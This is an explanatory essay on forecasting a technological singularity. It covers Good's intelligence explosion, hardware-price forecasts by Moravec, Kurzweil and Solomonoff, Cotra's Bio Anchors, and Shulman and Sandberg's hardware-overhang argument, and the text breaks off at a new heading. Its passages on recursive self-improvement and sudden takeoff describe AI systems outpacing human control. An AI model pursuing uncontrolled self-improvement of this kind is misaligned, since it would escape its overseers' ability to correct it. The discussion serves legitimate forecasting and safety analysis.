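# Computing power, algorithms and the forecasting of a technological singularity

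## What a singularity is, and what it means for one to be driven by hardware or software

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological change, driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast for ordinary expectations to hold. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) recounts how the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the technological sense in a 1993 essay, and how the futurist Ray Kurzweil took it up in his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*.

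Among people who take the idea of a singularity seriously, some expect it to come from more computing power, some from better algorithms, and many from both together. The cause affects how much warning anyone would get. A chip factory takes years to build, and outsiders can watch its construction, whereas a better algorithm can come out of one laboratory in a few weeks and run on existing machines.

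### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than any person can, its successors would design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

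Machines that keep designing better machines need not produce an "explosion". Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale of ability, the successor manages a gain of only 5 points, and the one after that 2.5. The machines keep improving forever but never gain more than 20 points in total. If the gains instead run 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, ability grows without limit. Good's premises do not determine which series describes the design of machines, or how long each round would take, and much of the later argument about hardware and software is about these two questions.

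Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would require both ideas and hardware. He wrote that nobody could design one without understanding more about the human brain or human thought, and he expected it to need "vast artificial neural circuitry". In a passage from the paper, collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he forecast that such a machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, but the century ended without one.

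### Three ideas under one word

Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, divided ideas about the singularity into three schools and described a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

The school of accelerating change observes that new technology speeds up the development of further technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In its strong form, it holds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, and that forecasters can therefore date future inventions fairly precisely. Yudkowsky places Kurzweil in this school. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045.

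The intelligence explosion is Good's loop. In its strong form, each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as each splitting atom does in a nuclear chain reaction. Progress would then run at the speed of transistors rather than human neurons, and would produce minds vastly more powerful than ours before meeting a physical limit.

The third school, the event horizon, is named after the boundary of a black hole, past which no outside observer can see. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours would make a future fundamentally different from anything before. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because you would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to predict its moves. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Vinge.

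The core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. Yudkowsky's example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Extending that curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099 contradicts the event horizon, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, under which progress after that arrival would be much faster than the old curve. The explosion and the event horizon conflict as well, since "superintelligence will follow quickly" is a prediction about what happens after smarter-than-human AI arrives.

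Yudkowsky is not quite right to credit Vinge with coining the word. *The coming technological singularity* (Vinge, 1993) reports an older remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke of accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, while he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, so the word had at least two meanings before most people had heard it.

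### The announcements of 2026

During 2026 several heads of technology companies said that the singularity had begun, or nearly. Elon Musk said so in January. According to LaPresse (2026), he likened it to an event horizon, a point of no return, and credited better algorithms, chips and data for the pace of AI. In May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind ended a product show by saying the world was in "the foothills of the singularity". In a later interview, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (Albergotti, 2026), he said he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in". In July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting that "the singularity is here", and sent the lecture to his newsletter's readers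 in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). By December Altman was making a slightly weaker claim, that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

All of these men run or own companies that sell AI, which is a reason for some caution. But the larger problem is that they were not all talking about the same thing.

If the word means accelerating change, there is evidence for the claim. The payments company Stripe (2026) told its investors in August that it dated the singularity from January 1st, meaning only "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as the rate at which people start firms. Kahn reports that incorporations through Stripe's service for new companies more than doubled, and that new sign-ups rose 50% in a year. These figures cover only Stripe's customers, and Stripe concedes that innovative businesses are more likely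 to choose it. Clark's stricter definition requires AI to speed up science as a whole until humans struggle to keep up. He pointed to AI's part in solving long-standing mathematical problems, and within days of his lecture mathematicians were still absorbing OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written papers on more than 370 open problems. Mathematics has plainly sped up, but medicine moves more slowly because a drug that AI designed in minutes would still need trials in patients.

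Good's meaning leads to a different conclusion, because Altman's own statements indicate that an intelligence explosion is not yet under way, though AI already does part of the work of AI research. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025, Altman described researchers' use of AI tools to build better AI as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". In recursive self-improvement, or RSI, AI improves AI without needing people. In December 2026 he was still discussing whether to "push the button on full RSI" and the limits he thought it would need.

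Failure of prediction is the hardest of the three to test. Altman said in December that he could make no confident prediction about 2029. In his lecture "Inside the Event Horizon", Clark predicted faster science and great wealth, but an event horizon of the strong kind would make such predictions impossible. Altman's essay draws on all three schools. It puts the world "past the event horizon", declares that "the takeoff has started" and describes progress as "one smooth curve".

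In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Altman's July remark by testing the present against several definitions of a singularity, including loss of human control and the merging of people with machines. He found that it met none of them. He also counted at most two of ten feats of top human ability as within AI's reach, but that count predates OpenAI's October papers and is probably out of date. His complaint that the executives had not defined their term holds up better, although Stripe and Clark have since defined theirs.

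### Compute, algorithms and data

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Making one takes compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the amount of computation used or available, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in operations per second. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and here the term covers both the network's design and the method for adjusting its parameters. Data are the texts, images and records of work the network learns from.

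During training, a computer processes the data and adjusts the network's parameters to improve its output. Inference is the use of the finished model, normally with its parameters fixed. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the data, and inference takes about 2 per parameter for every token the model handles. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same amount of compute, used for inference, would let the model generate about 30 trillion tokens. This matters for Good's loop because the chips that trained one artificial researcher could then run many copies of it.

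Better software lets a laboratory reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute puts the two on one scale:

E = A × C

Here C is physical compute and A is software efficiency relative to a base year, when A equals 1. If some level of capability took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the base year and takes 3 × 10²⁴ now, A has risen to 3. If the laboratory's physical compute has also grown by a factor of 4, E has grown by a factor of 3 × 4 = 12. With the old methods, the laboratory would need 12 times its old compute to do what it can do now. This does not mean its models are 12 times as capable, because E measures an input and the formula does not specify how much ability increases with it.

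Counting doublings is one way to divide the 12-fold gain in E between compute and software. Compute doubled twice and software efficiency doubled about 1.58 times, so compute accounts for 56% of the growth and software for 44%. Removing one input at a time gives fractions that add up to more than one, because the inputs multiply. E would have grown only 4-fold without the better software and 3-fold without the extra chips, so two-thirds of today's total would be missing in the first case and three-quarters in the second.

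### What "driven by" can mean

People who ask what drives AI may want to know which input produced the progress so far, which is scarcest now, or which would drive the feedback loop if AI began to improve itself. Even a clean split of past growth between hardware and software answers only the first question.

In a hypothetical laboratory, compute grew 100-fold over six years and software efficiency grew 10-fold. Measured in doublings, compute supplied two-thirds of the growth, so it was the main driver of past progress. But the laboratory has now used up the good records of expert work that its models learn from. Doubling its chips would raise the models' test scores by 1%, while doubling the records would raise them by 10%, so data is now the scarce input. Meanwhile, its AI systems have started to invent training algorithms. They can test an idea in a small run within a day, and each success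 produces a model that is better at finding the next one. They cannot speed up the building of a chip factory or make surgeons and engineers write down more of what they know, so if the laboratory has an intelligence explosion, better algorithms will drive it.

So compute, data and algorithms are each the right answer to a different one of the questions, even for the same laboratory on the same day. A choice between hardware and software hides this, especially because A includes improvements in both data and algorithms.

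The feedback loop can also run through hardware, investment and factories. Altman's essay describes loops in which AI helps to discover better algorithms and new kinds of computing hardware, revenue from AI pays for more data centres, and robots build more robots, chip plants and data centres. Loops through factories would presumably run more slowly than a loop through code. A shortage of one input can limit a loop that runs through another. If the invented laboratory's new algorithms are only useful with fresh expert data, its fast daily trials will achieve little without that data.

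### Paradigm shifts and regime changes

The answers can also change when the basic technique does. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the examples, methods and standards that scientists in a field share. They mostly solve puzzles within the paradigm. As results that do not fit it accumulate, the field may adopt a new one, with different problems and different standards for a good solution, as physics did when it moved from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's.

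The economist Giovanni Dosi applied the idea of a paradigm to technology in 1982. He defined a technological paradigm as a pattern for solving a chosen class of problems with chosen scientific principles and materials. Engineers then improve their products along a trajectory, in the directions the paradigm defines as progress. Aircraft engineers made propeller planes faster for decades, until the propeller tips came close to the speed of sound. The jet engine had different limits, and nobody could have predicted its rate of improvement from the record of propeller planes.

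A paradigm shift in technology occurs when one basic technical approach replaces another and has different limits and a different rate of improvement. AI went through one when researchers turned from hand-written rules to neural networks that learn from data, and the scarce input moved from experts' time towards compute and data. Good recognised that he could not predict the series of machines very far ahead, because ultraintelligent machines would design the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

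A regime change is a lasting change in the process that generates a trend, which makes earlier data a misleading guide to what follows. Suppose some measure of AI ability has doubled every year for ten years, and the doubling time then falls to six months. A forecaster made confident by the ten years of consistent data would extend the old trend and predict a 4-fold rise over the next two years, but the actual rise would be 16-fold.

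A paradigm shift can cause a regime change, but either can happen without the other. Chipmakers replaced one manufacturing technique after another while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. A government that bans chip exports, or an investor who permanently triples a laboratory's budget, can change the pace of a trend without changing how anyone builds AI.

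## The argument that cheap computing power brings a singularity

Many of the people who have put a date on the singularity, or on the machines that would start it, got that date by extending a graph of computer prices. Their argument has three premises:

1. Computers with the processing power of a human brain will become cheap, at a date that past trends let us estimate.
2. Within a few decades of that date, researchers will have software of human ability to run on them.
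3. Once machines have human ability, an intelligence explosion will follow.

If all three hold, a forecaster who can extend the price curve can estimate when the singularity will come. Few writers have defended the argument in this simple a form, and two of its best-known advocates, Ray Solomonoff and Ray Kurzweil, added conditions about software.

### How much computer is a brain?

The roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the best-known estimates. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

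1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) instructions per second for the whole brain. As a check, Moravec calculated that Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of one-thirtieth of that figure. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a loose check, since Moravec had no independent way to measure how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply.

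Moravec thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, because nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to do what any person can do. He expected such hardware before 2030. Ten years earlier, in his book *Mind Children*, he had estimated that a humanlike machine would need only a tenth as much computing power. If the trend continued, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would provide that much before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030.

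The hardware came roughly on time. In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner, a supercomputer costing around $100 million, passed 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, $10 million bought about ten times the computing power that *Mind Children* required. By the early 2020s a graphics card costing about $1,000 could do more than 10¹⁴ operations per second in low-precision arithmetic, which is Moravec's 1998 figure. His 2010 date was for the hardware alone, though people sometimes cite it as a prediction of human-level AI.

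Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's estimate. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he had expected $4,000 to buy a brain's worth of computing in 2019. In the 2001 essay, he expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023 and the computing power of all human brains together by 2049. The 2023 forecast was wrong, as a graphics card at about that price then performed roughly a hundredth of his figure in 16-bit arithmetic.

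Kurzweil thought such errors hardly mattered. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, a 200-fold disagreement about the brain's computing power shifts the predicted date by less than eight years. If doubling takes two years, the shift is about 15 years, so his argument depends on the fast growth continuing.

### Why Kurzweil expected the growth to last

Moore's Law alone could not support the first premise, because Kurzweil himself expected it to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He relied instead on what he called the law of accelerating returns. Under this law, progress in any single technology follows an S-curve. It is slow at first, then very fast, then levels off as the technology nears its limits. Another technology then takes over, with its own S-curve. In a reply to a critic, Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil explained that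 the pressure to find a replacement grows as the limits become apparent. Transistors, for example, came along when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes.

Kurzweil counted five such technologies in computing since the US census of 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. If each technology gives a 1,000-fold gain before it stalls, and its successor is ready in time, three in a row give a billionfold gain. The overall gain keeps growing even though each technology levels off, and Kurzweil took this smooth trend as grounds for forecasting with confidence.

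He also found that the growth was speeding up. When he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines, the doubling time fell from three years in the first half of the century to two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and to about one year by 2001. His explanation was a feedback loop between V, the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV

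Here a and b are constants. Better knowledge makes better computers, which help engineers to gain more knowledge, and the result is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then let spending on computers, N, grow exponentially as well, so that dW/dt = bNV. Now the growth rate itself rises exponentially. The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century data was

log₁₀ V = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

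where V is calculations per second for $1,000. It gives about 2.5 billion for the year 2000 and about 10¹⁶ for 2023. Even this curve never reaches infinity. Kurzweil's singularity is a stretch of growth so steep that it looks vertical to people living through it.

The argument is weakest in assuming that a new technology will take over when the old one reaches its limits. A strong incentive to find a replacement does not guarantee that one exists, or that anyone will find it in time. Moravec had some evidence that replacements usually arrive, though five technologies are a small sample. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers warned that chips were close to their limits, when research laboratories already had solutions to the problems they listed.

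Kurzweil expected the sixth paradigm to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, that would replace flat chips during the 2010s. Instead, chipmakers stayed with silicon, and AI developers got much of their extra speed from graphics chips, which run thousands of simple calculations side by side, and from less precise arithmetic. Computing power per dollar kept rising, as the law predicts, but more slowly than Kurzweil's curve. It rose from 2.5 billion operations per second for $1,000 in 2000 to about 2 × 10¹⁴ in 2023, which is a doubling every 17 months. Kurzweil saw a doubling every year in 2001 and expected the pace to increase.

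### The speed explosion

In Good's version of the third premise, machines design more intelligent machines, while the hardware version requires only that they design faster ones. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this second process a "speed explosion". He traces the idea to Solomonoff and quotes a short version of the argument that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 and later stopped endorsing.

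Suppose AI systems can design chips as well as human engineers can, and that chip speed doubles with every two years of the designers' own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then move onto the new chips and think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, and the two after that take six months. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

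After 20 doublings, the designers run about a million times faster than they did at the start, with two minutes of the fourth year left. The infinitely many remaining doublings would have to fit into those two minutes.

The sum includes only design time, but chips must also be manufactured. If manufacturing each new generation takes six months, however fast the designers think, the rounds last 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 years and settle towards half a year each. Ten doublings then take about nine years instead of just under four, and speed never becomes infinite, though doubling every six months would still be extraordinary. A generation that needed a new factory would take longer.

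The calculation also depends on each doubling taking the same amount of thought. If each one takes twice as much as the last, the designers' extra speed only cancels the extra work, and chip speed keeps doubling every two years.

Physics limits how fast any computer can run. Chalmers accepts this, but he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the limit. Even if the doublings in speed stopped early, machines could still end up thinking far faster than people.

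The loop also needs designers who run on the chips. Faster computers help human engineers much less, because the engineers still think at the same speed. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from ten years in the future. He did not believe this would make chip progress ten times faster.

Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, put money into the loop. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c be the size of the computer science community, counting artificial scientists, with the human community equal to 1. He let x be the computing power a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on artificial scientists:

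dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

By the first equation, the community grows by as much as the money buys. By the second, a bigger community makes computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff chose A = 0.1733 so that the human community alone would halve the price every four years. Starting from c = 1 and x = 1, the two equations combine into

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The community's growth depends on the square of its size, so c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive spending. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy a community's worth of artificial scientists (R = 1), the "infinity point" is 4.62 years away. With a hundredth of that spending it is 21.51 years away, so a 99% cut delays it by about 17 years.

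To estimate a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand artificial scientists would have cost $100 billion at that price, but only $100 million by 2025. If spending were $10 million a year from then on, his equations would reach infinity around 2036. He did not take the infinity literally, but expected the community to grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years. He also warned that continued price falls would depend on undiscovered technologies.

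By 2025 companies were spending thousands of times his $10 million a year on AI hardware, so a lack of money was not holding the loop back. His timetable also required a general theory of problem solving, which he called the most critical bottleneck and estimated was between 1 and 50 years away. Nobody has produced a theory that fits his description, but computers can already read almost any English text, an ability he expected five to ten years after the theory.

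### Does software follow hardware?

The speed explosion and Solomonoff's equations both start with machines that already do research as well as people, so cheap hardware leads to a singularity only if the second premise is true. Moravec argued for that premise using the history of AI. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power".

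Moravec's main evidence was what he called the big freeze. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers had to buy ever cheaper machines, so a typical AI program ran at about a million instructions per second throughout. After 1990 that figure doubled every year, reaching 500 million by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer cars across the country. Computer chess avoided the freeze because manufacturers lent their best machines to chess projects for the publicity, and it improved steadily for 40 years. The comparison between chess and the rest of AI is the most persuasive part of Moravec's case, although chess is a favourable example, because a chess program gets stronger almost automatically when it can examine more positions.

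The computer scientist Jaron Lanier replied that somebody still has to write the program. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) saw "absolutely no evidence" that people could write software capable of starting the process. He thought software followed a "reverse Moore's Law", becoming slower and more bloated as hardware improved, and he doubted that faster chips could overcome such problems without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

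Chalmers also thought software was the biggest bottleneck, which made hardware trends a poor guide to dates. In 2010 he wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. He pointed to similar doubts from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Since about 1960, Hofstadter had known computers as rigid machines that could fail because of a single typing error, and he expected that making them as fluid as a mind would take hundreds of years. By 2023 he had given up that view. In an interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said that part of him now expected AI to eclipse humans in 5 years and part of him in 20, and that he had no idea.

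Even Kurzweil called hardware with the computing power of a brain "necessary but not sufficient". He hoped to get the software by copying the design of a human brain, which robots the size of blood cells would scan in detail by 2030.

The software eventually came from training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, so nobody had to write the knowledge in by hand or copy it from a brain. Moravec came closest to foreseeing this. He noticed that as computers grew faster, learning programs set their many parameters better than "overburdened programmers" could. He also expected manufacturers to do the training once, on factory computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, and then copy the results into every robot. Lanier's objection that people could not write the software is therefore much weaker now. His remark about unforeseen intellectual achievements was more accurate,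 since today's language models rely on the transformer, a network design that researchers introduced only in 2017.

But training is also a problem for the way Moravec and Kurzweil set their dates, which was to estimate how much computing power it takes to *run* a mind. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train and was still far from human ability. The $1,000 computer that Moravec expected to match the brain would need about 32 years to perform that many operations. Producing a mind can take vastly more computation than running it for a day, so a forecaster has to estimate both.

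### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report usually known as Bio Anchors, which is the modern form of the hardware argument. She asked when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an earlier review by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes her method. Like Moravec, she began with the computation a human brain does, then estimated how much compute it would take to train a neural network of that size with the algorithms of 2020. Since nobody knew the answer, she used several reference points, or anchors, and gave each a weight. One anchor was the total computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. Others differed in how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds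 to years, because a network that must wait longer to learn whether it succeeded needs more compute for each attempt it learns from.

To turn the requirement into a date, she projected the effective compute of the richest developers from their spending, falling prices and better algorithms. With a constant growth rate, the sum is

years to wait = log(compute required ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

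Cotra thus quantified the second premise. She did not need to know how the software would work, because she assumed that enough trial and error on enough hardware would find it. Holden Karnofsky, who defended her framework on his blog Cold Takes, granted that AI would almost certainly not be developed that way, but he expected people to work hard to remove other bottlenecks.

Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved her estimate to about 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander looked for the mistake, using a comparison John Crox made in 2025 with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. She was fairly close on spending and the price of computing, but she had expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and Epoch's figure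 was 200%.

A simplified calculation separates the two errors. Alexander describes the gap between 2020's compute and the requirement as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. At constant rates, crossing it would take:

| Rates used | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Epoch's rate for physical compute, Cotra's for algorithms | 4.7-fold | 18 |
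| Cotra's rate for physical compute, Epoch's for algorithms | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Epoch's rates for both | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting the software rate alone removes nine of the ten years. Cotra's own date was later than the first row suggests, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, that version's date moved from 2043 to 2030.

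Cotra took her software rate mainly from a study of image-recognition programs by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. It found that the compute needed to match an early network called AlexNet halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, an improvement of nearly 70% a year and more than double the rate she used. She lowered the rate because researchers could aim directly at a narrow test like image recognition, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI directly. Alexander thinks she should have raised it instead. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the easy gains, and later work found much faster progress on harder tasks.

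Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist cited this at the time and complained that an elaborate forecast could depend on one or two rough guesses. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the more technical criticism that Cotra had used single values for the rate of software progress and the fall in computing prices, when she should have used ranges that change over time. He argued that this made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters favoured by early 2026.

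Alexander criticises the compute requirement less, because he thinks the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out. But one of his readers, David Schneider-Joseph, found a problem with it, which Alexander shared in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had judged the algorithms of 2020 to be roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons don't depend on the state of algorithms in 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Yet the starting year matters a great deal, because the model reduces the compute needed for training with every year of software progress after it. Twenty extra years at Cotra's rate of 30% a year would cut the requirement by a factor of about 190, and at Epoch's rate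 by a factor of more than three billion.

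## The argument that software is the limit, and why that implies a sharper event

The hardware argument fails if researchers have computers as powerful as the brain for decades and still cannot program them to match it. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) argued that the longer the software takes, the more sudden the singularity will be, because computers will keep improving in the meantime.

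Carl Shulman worked at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and Anders Sandberg worked at Oxford. They presented the argument at a conference in Munich, and Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised it on his blog. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Computing power gets steadily cheaper, whether or not AI research is going well.
2. Human-level AI also needs new ideas. These come rarely and mostly one after another, so extra researchers and faster machines do little to hurry them.
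3. If ideas are the scarce input, hardware will pass the level needed to run a human-level AI and go on improving for years before anyone has the software.
4. Whoever then finds the software can immediately run many copies of the AI, or a faster or larger version of it.
5. The more machine intelligence there is at the start, the faster and bigger the intelligence explosion.

Whether the explosion would then keep itself going is a separate question. The argument is about how abruptly it would begin.

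### Why the ideas might come slowly

Sandberg thought better hardware had helped AI, but less than its growth would suggest. It had allowed impressive progress in chess, text processing and computer vision, and let researchers use larger datasets. The spread of computing had also drawn more clever people into the field. But in many areas the link between hardware and performance was weak, and better software often produced the bigger jumps. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence.

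His explanation was that AI research has a serial bottleneck, meaning that some steps cannot start until others finish. He doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working for ten years, although the total amount of work is the same. If human-level AI needs ten more discoveries, each of which builds on the one before and takes at least a year to test, no number of researchers can achieve it in under ten years.

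The billionfold comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because intelligence has no unit in which to measure a billionfold gain. Chess does have a rating scale, on which a player 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, shows that computers' chess ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing capacity and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially. If each doubling of computing power adds a fixed number of points, exponential growth in hardware will raise ratings only at a steady rate, even if hardware is the only limit on chess programs.

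Moravec observed that much of the billionfold growth also never reached AI researchers, who worked on ever cheaper machines until about 1990. The link between hardware and performance has become much stronger since 2010. Language models improve fairly reliably with more training, and Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the leading ones has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. Sandberg's evidence about hardware is therefore out of date, but his point about discoveries that have to come in sequence doesn't depend on it.

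### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

A hardware overhang is computing capacity that already exists when software able to exploit it first appears. According to AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, with such an overhang, many powerful AI systems probably exist as soon as one does. If the software instead comes before the hardware is cheap, the first powerful AI is very expensive and stays rare for a while.

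Sandberg expected a less sharp event if hardware is the limit. The first human-level AI would run on close to the largest computer its makers could afford, leaving little capacity for more copies. The number of copies could grow only as fast as the hardware did.

Suppose that running one human-level AI takes a $100 million computer, that no project can spend more than that, and that computing power per dollar doubles every two years. If the software is ready when the hardware is, a project can run one copy at first, two copies after two years and 32 after ten. If the software arrives ten years later, a project can run 32 copies on the first day with the same budget, and people have not had a decade to get used to human-level AI. A delay of 20 years would raise the number on the first day to 1,024.

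The project could also use the extra hardware to run its AI faster. Salamon (2011) pointed out that software minds, unlike biological ones, can think faster whenever faster hardware becomes available. An AI running at 32 times human speed would do a year of human thinking in about 11 days. This works only if the later hardware can speed up a single line of thought, but much of the recent growth in computing power has come from doing more calculations in parallel.

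The date is also harder to predict if software is the limit. Forecasters can follow the price of computing, but the last missing idea might come next year or in 30 years, after a long run of disappointing results. So Shulman and Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early singularity that starts gradually, while pessimists should expect a late one that is very sharp. Sandberg thought it "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity".

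He also thought the late, sharp kind was more dangerous. Most societies would be unprepared and would have little time to make the AIs docile. The first group to succeed would gain a large advantage, which would tempt competitors to compromise on safety.

The argument assumes that chips keep improving. If they stop, a singularity could be late but smooth, because no overhang would build up during the wait. Suppose chips stop improving when a human-level AI would still need 1,000 times more computing power than anyone can afford, and better algorithms halve the requirement every four years. The AI would arrive 40 years later and still take up the largest computer available.

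The other assumption is that the missing software arrives more or less all at once, and computer chess is a counterexample. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) reports tests of a modern chess program at lower and lower processor speeds. The program still played at Garry Kasparov's level with 68 million instructions per second, about the speed of a 486 chip, which was common in home computers of the mid-1990s. The overhang peaked at slightly more than ten years, or between 100 and 1,000 times the necessary compute. Yet chess ratings rose steadily, because programmers found their improvements a few at a time. A large overhang therefore produces a sudden event only if a single discovery lets programs use most of it.

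### When developers have to train the AI first

The 2010 argument compares the hardware available for an AI with the hardware needed to run one. Modern developers also have to train the AI, which takes vastly more computation, and this changes both halves of the argument.

A long wait with idle hardware is less likely if human-level AI needs a huge training run, because such an AI cannot be built on computers that are only powerful enough to run it, however clever its designers are. Researchers also find many of their methods by experimenting on large machines, so hardware and software advance together. And developers don't leave their computers idle until a theory comes along. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, and that in 2025 roughly half of it was used for research and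 training and half for serving customers.

Developers still have some room to increase the compute they use for final training runs. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments, and less for the final runs that produced its models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at around 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, and the combined share of the five leading developers at probably under half. A developer with a sufficiently valuable discovery could try to rent more, but it would have to outbid the customers who already use much of that hardware.

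The slack would matter most if a breakthrough needed only as much compute as leading models used a few years earlier. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that the biggest data centre of December 2025 could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than 20 times in a month. If someone found a way to get human-level AI from a run of that size, there would be a large overhang of the kind Shulman and Sandberg described. There would be almost no overhang if the discovery worked only at the largest scale anyone could afford.

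### How many copies a training cluster can run

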